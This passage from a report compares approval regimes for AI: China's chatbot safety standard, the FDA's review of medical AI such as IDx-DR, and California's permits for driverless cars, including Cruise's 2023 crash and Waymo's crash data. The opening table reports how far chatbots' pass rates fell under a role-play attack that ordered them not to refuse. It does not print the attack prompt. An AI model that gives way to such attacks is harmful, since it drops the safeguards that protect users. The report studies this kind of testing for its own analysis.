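| With the hostile character | 98.8% | 75.4% |
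| With the character and the order not to refuse | 90.6% | 61.4% |

The average for all the models tested fell from 92.8 to 76 percent, although the underlying questions had not changed. The Chinese models improved slightly at the second step, while their refusals rose from 80 to 98 percent of answers. Their final average was still just above the pass mark. However, the attack was crude and openly anti-socialist, so Chinese models may have recognised it easily. A subtler attack, or one aimed at someone's private data, could give quite different results.

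### Clear rules and teaching to the test

A published pass mark has practical advantages. A start-up can test its model before applying, and knows that larger competitors face the same mark. Where the standard is the basis for the decision, an official who wants to reject a model has to point to a test result. Outsiders can run similar tests, as the Tongji researchers did.

Developers can train models for a known test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it does not require developers to keep the final test questions separate from those used in training. A model could therefore learn to handle familiar questions and still fail on new ones. To limit this, the standard requires monthly updates to the question bank, and surprise questions from officials should also help.

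The same problem affects the Tongji results. Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped draft the standard, published the set of 2,100 questions in 2024. Some developers may have trained on it since then, and the study cannot separate the effect of that training from a real improvement in safety.

Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) argues that the rule on "lawful sources" of training data keeps out material that the authorities have censored. A model trained this way may have no information about an event, so a user cannot get the facts by rephrasing the question. The 5 percent rule could reinforce this by excluding a whole news site because of a small share of its articles.

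Observers disagree about whether regulators are putting "AI in chains" or giving it a "helping hand", according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics*. The growth in filings suggests that the rules have not stopped companies from launching chatbots, but it doesn't show what those chatbots leave out. Developers could publish separate scores for political content and for harm to individuals, which would at least show what a pass had protected.

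### Who chose the list

The public could comment on the draft Measures in 2023. The lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) write in *平衡与发展* that these comments led the government to exempt research and internal use. The exemption mainly helped companies. The government also invited feedback on a draft of the standard in May 2024. The final version has more detail on protecting personal information and copyrighted works than an earlier draft. However, the translators of the Standardization Administration of China's text doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

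The standard lists 41 drafting organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. None appears to be a consumer group or to represent people whom chatbots have defamed or misled. Companies that must pass the test therefore had a larger formal role in writing it than the people it is meant to protect.

After a service is released, anyone can complain to the company that runs it, and the company must explain how it handles complaints and how long it will take. Users can also complain to the authorities. But they cannot look up the model's test results. Services must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, and the CAC publishes only basic facts, such as the company's name and the service's purpose. A parent choosing a homework chatbot can confirm that the model passed, but cannot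 find out whether it scored 90 percent or 99, or which questions it failed.

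## Medical AI and the US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA reviews medical devices one product at a time, whereas China applies the same pass marks to every public chatbot. The evidence the FDA requires depends on how risky a device is and whether a similar one is already on sale. Software counts as a medical device if its developer intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The developer of such software usually needs FDA authorisation, by one of three routes, before selling it.

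| Route | Type of device | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already on the market, called the predicate | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate |
| De Novo classification | New in kind, with low or moderate risk | The device is safe and effective in its own right |
| Premarket approval | Highest risk, such as many life-sustaining implants | The device is safe and effective, normally with evidence from clinical trials |

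Nearly all AI devices have come through the 510(k) route, which does not require a developer to recruit patients and test the device on them, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). A device that wins De Novo classification can serve as the predicate for later devices, which can then become predicates themselves. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) warns that gaps in evidence can spread along these chains. For example, if nobody properly tested the first X-ray tool, a second tool that matches it may be no better.

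The FDA requires evidence about the product, and it also requires device makers to run a quality management system under rules that incorporate parts of the international standard ISO 13485.

### The IDx-DR trial

More than 24,000 Americans lose vision each year to diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The AI system IDx-DR examines photographs of a patient's retinas and reports within seconds whether the patient has more than mild disease, without needing a doctor to interpret the images. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

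*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no known retinopathy, all of whom gave written consent. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. A specialist photographer then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a retinal scan of the same patients. Three expert readers graded the photographs without seeing the software's answers, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

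The software's developer, IDx, paid for the trial. To keep the company from influencing the result, an outside firm locked the software before the first patient enrolled and withheld the data from IDx until the end.

The trial's two main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it reports as free of it. The researchers set their goals in advance, with advice from the FDA. To succeed, they had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent.

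| Measure | Minimum to rule out | Higher target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The article calls the higher targets "superiority endpoints" and reports that the software exceeded both. The whole interval for specificity is above the target. The best estimate for sensitivity is also above its target, but the interval extends below it, and the true figure could be as low as 82 percent. The formal test used the lower minimum, and with 198 diseased patients in the analysis, a measured sensitivity of about 82 percent would also have passed.

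The trial also showed why testing in ordinary clinics matters. A nearly identical version of the software had found 97 percent of cases in a laboratory dataset. The researchers attribute much of the drop in the trial to a stricter reference standard and to photographs taken by ordinary clinic staff.

### What the results mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose the software examines 1,000 people with usable photographs, and 23.8 percent of them have more than mild retinopathy, the prevalence Abràmoff and colleagues report.

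| | Has the disease | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reports disease | 208 | 71 | 279 |
| Software reports no disease | 30 | 691 | 721 |
| Total | 238 | 762 | 1,000 |

About one in four people the software flags do not have the disease, and about 4 percent of the people who get a negative result do have it. Given the confidence intervals, the software could miss 21 to 43 people and wrongly flag 56 to 89.

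These figures depend on how common the disease is among the people tested. The researchers recruited some people with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases to measure sensitivity. Among the other 500 participants in the analysis, only 97 (19 percent) had the disease. In a clinic where the rate was 10 percent, about half the flags would be wrong, even though the software would be just as accurate.

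A wrong flag sends the patient to an eye specialist, who should discover the mistake. A missed case is more serious, but the software caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight. Many patients would otherwise have had no test, since fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye exams as often as doctors recommend. If 500 of the 1,000 patients would have skipped their exams, about 119 of those 500 have the disease. All 119 would go undiagnosed without the software, which would find roughly 104 of them.

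The headline figures exclude some patients. The software could not read the photographs of 33 people whom the experts had graded, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower the sensitivity to about 83 percent. Black participants were also more likely to be missing from the analysis (34 of 265, or 13 percent) than white participants (34 of 557, or 6 percent). The article describes this difference as not statistically significant, but a gap this wide between two groups of that size would rarely arise by chance. Some of the missing participants lacked an expert grading rather than a readable photograph, so the software may not have caused the difference.

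A negative result also covers only one disease. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them. A patient who took "no disease detected" to mean healthy eyes might skip an exam that would have caught glaucoma.

### What the FDA has authorised since

IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used it. The manufacturer has also accepted liability by contract, which remains unusual. A second autonomous eye-screening system, EyeArt, was cleared in 2020. The maker of a third, AEYE-DS, has published results from three trials with more than 1,200 patients (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*). *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved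 autonomous AI system* describes how the developer of IDx-DR adapted it to a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina. For this version, the developer ran a new trial at eight practices, again with written consent and FDA advice on the goals.

By September 2026 the FDA's list of AI devices had grown to 1,614 authorisations, most of them for radiology. One recent addition finds and describes lesions on breast ultrasounds and drafts the report, according to *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports* (Reuter, 2026).

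### Approving updates in advance

Developers often want to retrain their software after release, and a significant change normally needs a new application. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a range of future updates along with the original product. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes the plan's three parts: the changes the developer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and an assessment of their effects.

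The FDA published its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. A developer can include a plan in an application by any of the three routes. The developer can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new application, but some modifications still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

Suppose an eye-screening company wants to retrain its software every year on photographs from new clinics. Its plan could require each new version to find at least 85 percent of cases among 1,000 new patients. If a version failed, the company would have to keep the old one. The plan would not cover teaching the software to detect glaucoma, because that is a new medical use.

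If the plan's test required only that each version be no more than one percentage point less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower sensitivity by five points without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum sensitivity would prevent this. Either way, the FDA approves the test, but the company runs it and decides whether the new version has passed.

### How many devices had clinical testing

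Many authorised devices have much less public evidence behind them than IDx-DR. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

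Even when a study is reported, the report may include little detail. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that, of the 13 recalled devices with a reported study, only four had details of the study's design and only one had separate information about men and women.

Most such studies also measure accuracy rather than patients' health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared* counts three devices that researchers had tested on patient outcomes. Even the IDx-DR trial measured whether the software detected the disease, and did not follow patients to see whether more of them kept their sight.

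### Early recalls

Lee and colleagues published the best-known study of recalls in JAMA Health Forum in August 2025. They matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3 percent, in 182 recall events. (A recall can be a repair, such as a software fix, or removal from the market.) Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events. Recalls within a year of clearance made up 43.4 percent of the events, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

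That figure refers to recall events, and a single device could account for many of them. Only about 3.4 percent of the devices had a recall in their first year.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly. But large companies may also have more customers to report faults and more staff to investigate them, so better detection may explain some of the difference.

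Ren and colleagues' results make the link between testing and recalls less certain. In their raw figures, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one. After they accounted for other characteristics, the estimated one-year risk for a typical device was 4.9 percent without a study (1.6 to 16.8 percent) and 3.7 percent with one (1.2 to 12.7 percent). These uncertainty intervals largely overlap.

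Hardware had a much stronger association with recalls. Manufacturers recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1 percent of stand-alone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, so faulty equipment may have caused some of the extra recalls they linked to missing validation. Both studies give reason to worry about untested devices, but neither can show how many recalls clinical trials would have prevented.

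### The cost of delay

Medical companies argue that demanding more evidence can also hurt patients. In its letter *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay access to useful tools, discourage investment and let other countries take the lead in medical AI. The Chamber says this could happen if the rules err "in either direction", so it is not simply arguing for weaker rules.

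The early recalls suggest that faster access also means some patients receive a faulty product before anyone finds the fault. Lee and colleagues propose requiring tests on patients before release, or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Expiring clearances would get useful devices to patients sooner, but the first patients would still bear the risk of an untested device.

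The length of the delay depends on the disease. IDx-DR went from its first trial patient to authorisation in about 15 months because researchers could check its answers against expert gradings immediately. A trial that waited to see which patients lost their sight would take years. Recall counts cannot settle the argument, because they measure faults in products rather than injuries or the harm to people who went without a device.

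### Generative AI and therapy chatbots

Generative AI is harder to test than IDx-DR because IDx-DR can give only a few answers, while a therapy chatbot can respond to the same message in countless ways. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices in 2024 and digital mental-health devices in November 2025.

By 29 September 2026, the FDA had still not authorised any generative AI product for a mental-health condition or issued guidance after the 2025 meeting, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from an app company. In July 2026 it cleared Motivista, a prescription app for some symptoms of schizophrenia, but the app is not a conversational AI. Someone who discusses their depression with a general-purpose chatbot is usually using a product the FDA has never reviewed, because the developer does not market it as a treatment.

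In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. On its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. As Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*, one of the paper's main ideas is that the FDA could judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. Software that explains a blood test would rank low on both scales, while software that changes an insulin dose by itself would rank high.

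Testing would resemble a doctor's training. A device would first undergo standard tests of its medical knowledge and safety, then be shown to work with real patients or actors playing them. It could also run alongside doctors without affecting care, as Amsterdam's model did in its 2022 test. After release, companies might repeat the tests and have clinicians review samples of the device's answers.

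The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the agency has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. She also criticises the paper for not explaining how a developer should set the pass marks for a device whose answers vary. A sensitivity of 75 percent had a clear meaning for IDx-DR, but nobody has settled on an equivalent for a conversation about suicide.

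### Use before authorisation

The FDA has loosened some of its requirements while it considers a policy. Its updated guidance on decision-support software and wearable monitors lets products that meet certain criteria go on sale without an application, according to JD Supra's *TEMPO pilot enrollment begins*.

The FDA's official notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), describes a pilot that goes further, allowing selected companies to offer devices for uses the agency has not yet authorised. The devices must support clinician-supervised treatment for conditions including diabetes, chronic pain, depression and anxiety, and must not pose a potential for serious risk. Companies must collect data on how patients fare, share it with the FDA and eventually apply for authorisation. The agency plans to admit up to about 40 companies.

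The FDA had chosen four companies for the pilot by August 2026. One of them, Limbic, offers Medicare patients 20-minute therapy sessions by telephone with an AI voice agent, under a clinician's oversight, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Limbic has some strong evidence, including a randomised, double-blind study in Nature Medicine. But *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, points out that the public record does not show exactly what the FDA reviewed before selecting the company.

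### Consent to a trial and a say over approval

Patients could refuse to join the IDx-DR trial, and an ethics board approved the study at each site. But their consent covered only participation. A patient who thought the 75 percent minimum was too low could stay out of the trial, but had no vote on the minimum or on whether the FDA should authorise the software. The patients who later used IDx-DR had no part in the trial.

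Patients can comment on the FDA's general policies. According to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), they were among the hundreds of people and organisations that responded to the discussion paper. Patient groups have called for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health. The FDA does not have to follow their advice. Patients have even less influence over individual products, because the agency normally reviews applications in confidence.

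TEMPO could weaken protections for trial participants. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a page of questions and answers, includes the federal rules on informed consent and ethics boards among the rules that the agency may choose not to enforce. The agency decides this company by company, so joining the pilot does not mean that a company has stopped asking for consent. Ordinary consent to medical treatment is also separate from consent to research. But if the FDA did waive the research rules for a therapy service, patients could help produce the evidence for its authorisation without anyone asking whether they wanted to take part in a study. They could still decline the service, though that would be hard for someone with depression who cannot find another therapist.

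## Permits for driverless cars

A pedestrian cannot turn down a driverless taxi on the same street the way a patient can turn down an AI therapist. In California, driverless taxis need approval from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the cars for driving on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates limousines and ride-hailing companies, approves them for carrying passengers.

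### Two approvals

A company first tests its cars with a safety driver who can take over, then tests them with nobody at the wheel, and then applies to the DMV for a deployment permit. The CPUC's four passenger programmes follow similar stages, according to CPUC (2022):

| CPUC programme | Safety driver | Fares | DMV permit the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Yes | No | Testing |
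| Driverless pilot | No | No | Driverless testing |
| Drivered deployment | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| Driverless deployment | No | Yes | Deployment |

For either driverless programme, the company must also submit a plan for protecting its passengers, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

In June 2022 the CPUC gave its first driverless deployment permit to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The permit limited Cruise to 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph and never in heavy rain or fog. A mistake at midnight would endanger fewer people than one at rush hour, but driving only at night also provides little information about how the cars would handle rush-hour traffic.

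### The August 2023 vote

By 2023 Cruise and its competitor Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, wanted to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city could object, but California law leaves the decision to the state.

City transport officials and the fire department told the CPUC that the cars had stopped in traffic, held up buses and got in the way of emergency crews. The fire department had counted 55 such incidents that year by early August. Its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said the cars were "not ready for prime time". The companies replied that their cars had killed nobody and crashed less often than human drivers.

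Both sides could be right, because a driverless car can block a fire engine without hitting anyone. Someone waiting for that engine may die, and no crash database will link the death to the car.

On 10 August, after more than six hours of public comment, the commission voted 3 to 1 for the expansion. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he voted yes because he believed the technology could make roads safer. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted no, wanted a fuller explanation of the problems with emergency crews before approving it. The commission had no standard for judging the companies because it had set no limit on crashes or blocked fire engines.

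A week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine that was answering an emergency call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and the company agreed.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a collision with the side of the car, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judge in *Rise of the machines* that the dragging probably injured her further.

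Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, that a bad internet connection had probably interrupted it, and that people who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it.

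The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. The CPUC also suspended the permits it had issued to Cruise. Cruise later paid a $112,500 penalty for withholding information from regulators and gave up its robotaxi business, according to NBC Bay Area.

Regulators can act on a crash only if they know what happened, and in this case Cruise held the recording. It could have reported the dragging in one sentence on 3 October. Instead, its cars carried passengers for another three weeks with software that might have dragged someone else.

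### The 2026 rules

The DMV published draft changes in April 2025 and adopted a revised version a year later. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several changes that address the fire department's complaints. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company must then direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

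The DMV can also limit how many cars a company runs, how fast they go, or where and in what weather they drive, without suspending the company's whole permit. Companies must report braking incidents, stranded vehicles and miles driven as well as collisions. The CPUC's requirements for robotaxis have not changed, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

A company with ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 test miles before moving to the next stage. That is enough to identify a terrible driver but not a mediocre one. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash are consistent with a rate of up to 60 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so a car could complete the test without a crash even if its crash rate were 15 times theirs.

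### The safety case

The new rules also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. The company starts with a main claim, such as "this car can carry passengers without a driver on San Francisco's surface streets". It breaks that claim into smaller, testable claims, sets a criterion for each, and attaches the test results.

One smaller claim might be that the car never moves after a collision if a person could be underneath. To support it, the company could place dummies under a car on a test track, simulate thousands of impacts and check how often the software misjudges where the person is. A reviewer could then ask what happens if the sensors lose sight of the person, as someone might have asked Cruise. But if nobody at the company thinks of a person under the car, the argument will omit this claim and may still look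 complete.

Waymo's public data page, *Safety Impact*, describes the main claim of the company's safety case as "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo chooses the criteria that define "unreasonable". A safety case requires more evidence about the product than a management-system standard does, but it contains a quantitative safety threshold only if the company or the regulator sets one. The DMV's announcement mentions no maximum crash rate.

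### How many miles would be enough

A company could instead drive its cars until their record shows that they are safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND paper by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how long that would take. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph, and a single death would mean driving further. Meeting this test would still not show that the cars were safer than human drivers.

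Proving that they are better takes much longer. Let λ₀ be the human death rate and λ₁ the cars' true rate. Kalra and Paddock estimate the required miles as

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95 percent, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars are 20 percent safer, λ₁ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, and n is about 11 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars 518 years to drive. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces the distance to 5 billion miles, but a fleet that really was 20 percent safer would then fail the test half the time.

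The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two death rates, so small improvements are extremely hard to prove. Proving a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles. An 80 percent improvement would take about 580 million, based on an exact calculation because the formula is unreliable when it predicts only a few deaths.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so a company can prove that its cars injure fewer people long before it can prove that they kill fewer. Kalra and Paddock estimate that cars would have to drive 161 million miles to demonstrate a 20 percent reduction in reported injuries.

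Tests that concentrate on dangerous situations can reveal a bad driver much sooner. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan, without needing to put it on a public road. The system showed only 6 of 14 required driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human. A good result would be harder to interpret, because it would cover only the situations in the test.

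### Waymo's record

Waymo has now driven enough miles to make some of RAND's comparisons. The company's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made a separate comparison using an earlier part of that record.

| Analysis | Driverless miles | Crashes per mile, compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
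|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death: 95% fewer | 85–99% |
| Waymo | Same | Any reported injury: 82% fewer | 79–85% |
| Waymo | Same | An airbag inflates in any vehicle: 82% fewer | 77–85% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Serious enough for a person to report to police: 68% fewer | 60–75% |

Waymo publishes its intervals only as charts. The intervals in the table are calculated from its crash counts (about 3, 183 and 80), assuming the human rate is known exactly. All four rows include crashes regardless of who caused them.

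Waymo's cars have also injured fewer pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers would have. The company counts seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers, and nine with cyclists, compared with 65. Teoh and colleagues, who studied fewer miles, found three cyclist crashes and could not tell whether the cars' rate was better or worse than that of human drivers.

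*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers. The reduction was still 90 percent when Swiss Re compared Waymo only with people driving recent cars, so newer brakes and sensors explain little of the difference.

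### How fair the comparison is

Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, whereas human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. To make the crash counts more comparable, Teoh and colleagues read 736 descriptions of driverless and supervised crashes and kept the 22 percent for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. These judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" as a yes, which biases the comparison against the driverless cars.

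The choice of human benchmark matters even more. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy areas where its taxis mostly drive. Teoh and colleagues do neither, and they include human drivers from across the wider urban area. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with their benchmark would shrink the San Francisco reduction from 90 percent to 47 percent. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts the company's crashes more broadly than everyone else's. Waymo still comes out well ahead, so it is much more certain that the improvement is large than exactly how large it is.

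About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crash sample had nobody inside, which reduces injuries even if the driving is no better. But the empty cars can't explain why pedestrians fared so well or why airbags inflated less often.

Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average does not make a fleet "safe", though the comparison does show what happens when Waymo replaces the driving people actually do.

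### What remains open

Both analyses exclude freeways, where a fleet with an excellent record on city streets can still be dangerous. On 17 November 2026 the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

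The results also do not show whether Waymo's competitors are safe, and most of those companies do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes other companies by comparing types of crash, but without mileage data it cannot show how often their cars crash. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal data before fleets grow much larger.

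Crash rates don't measure the harm San Francisco's fire chief complained about, and a better average does little for the people driverless cars still hit. According to the national road-safety agency, NHTSA (2026), a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school on 23 January 2026, and federal investigators opened an inquiry. The child's injuries were minor. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo was, or may have been, the main cause of 10 of its 64 driverless crashes.

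The largest gap in the evidence is on deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than RAND's 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash and leaves out freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile. At the IIHS rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over their first 50 million miles. They were involved in none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

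Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles Waymo drove to June 2026. Reyes Law, a Texas law firm, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymos through August and says nobody has proved the cars caused them. In San Francisco, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind in a pile-up. In Dallas, a car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over those 271.3 million miles about 15 percent of the time. The steep fall in serious injuries makes it likely that Waymo also reduces deaths, but the number of fatal crashes does not yet prove it. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to report deaths separately.

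### Careful and competent drivers

Britain chose a stricter standard for driverless cars than matching the average driver. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. In 2025 the government said it planned to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilot taxi services from spring 2026.

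A careful driver is sober, but alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of the fatal crashes in Kalra and Paddock's American figures. If drunk drivers account for few of the miles driven, removing the deaths in those crashes would lower the human rate to about 0.64 per 100 million miles. A fleet would then need to drive roughly 466 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. This stricter limit is better for pedestrians but even harder to verify by driving.

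The United Nations' vehicle rules avoid part of this problem by testing specific situations. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Its guidance describes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, this driver travels about 19 metres before braking. When another car cuts in, the system must avoid any crash that the model driver would have avoided.

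An engineer can check this on a track before release. However, the model covers only a few situations, such as another car cutting in or braking suddenly ahead. A system could handle all of them safely and still do what the Cruise car did.

In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to the UN's main vehicle forum for a vote in June. The draft also uses a competent and careful driver as its benchmark. Manufacturers would need a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring after release, so the draft sets standards for both the product and the organisation.

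### Releasing cars that are only slightly better

Waiting for excellent driverless cars also leads to deaths. If human drivers killed 40,000 people a year, and driverless cars that were 10 percent safer could take over a quarter of the driving, releasing them would save about 1,000 lives a year. A ten-year wait for better cars would then result in about 10,000 additional deaths.

In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017), also at RAND, used a model to compare releasing cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they considered, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. The early cars save some people immediately, and engineers can use what they learn from those cars to improve them.

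The result depends on the public tolerating the early crashes. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that a backlash could stop the industry. Backlash has since stopped individual companies' programmes. Teoh and colleagues blame single crashes for the end of Uber's programme, whose test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and of Cruise's.

The policy is also hard to apply. Proving a 10 percent reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. A regulator who promised to release cars once they achieved that reduction would have to rely on simulations, injury rates and the company's safety case, and could easily approve cars that caused 10 percent more deaths than human drivers.

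That mistake would harm many people who never agreed to take part. The patients in the IDx-DR trial signed consent forms, and a taxi passenger at least chooses to get in. The woman the Cruise car dragged was only crossing a street. Early release could save lives overall while moving some of the danger from passengers to pedestrians, and a model that counts only total deaths would not show that shift.

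Defenders of early release can reply that nobody consents to human drivers either. States let 16-year-olds practise on public roads, although they crash far more than adults, and requiring every pedestrian's agreement would ban all cars. This is a good answer to the demand for individual consent, but a weaker one to a city's demand for a say, because San Francisco's elected government objected and the state overruled it. In Britain, a driverless service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local licensing authority.

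Waymo's injury record has made the safety objection much weaker than it was in 2023, at least on city streets. A local veto today might keep out cars that would spare dozens of pedestrians from injury. But San Francisco's fire department did not need a veto, because in August 2023 the commission could have required the companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and move their cars out of an area on request, as the state has since done.

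## Release decisions inside frontier AI companies

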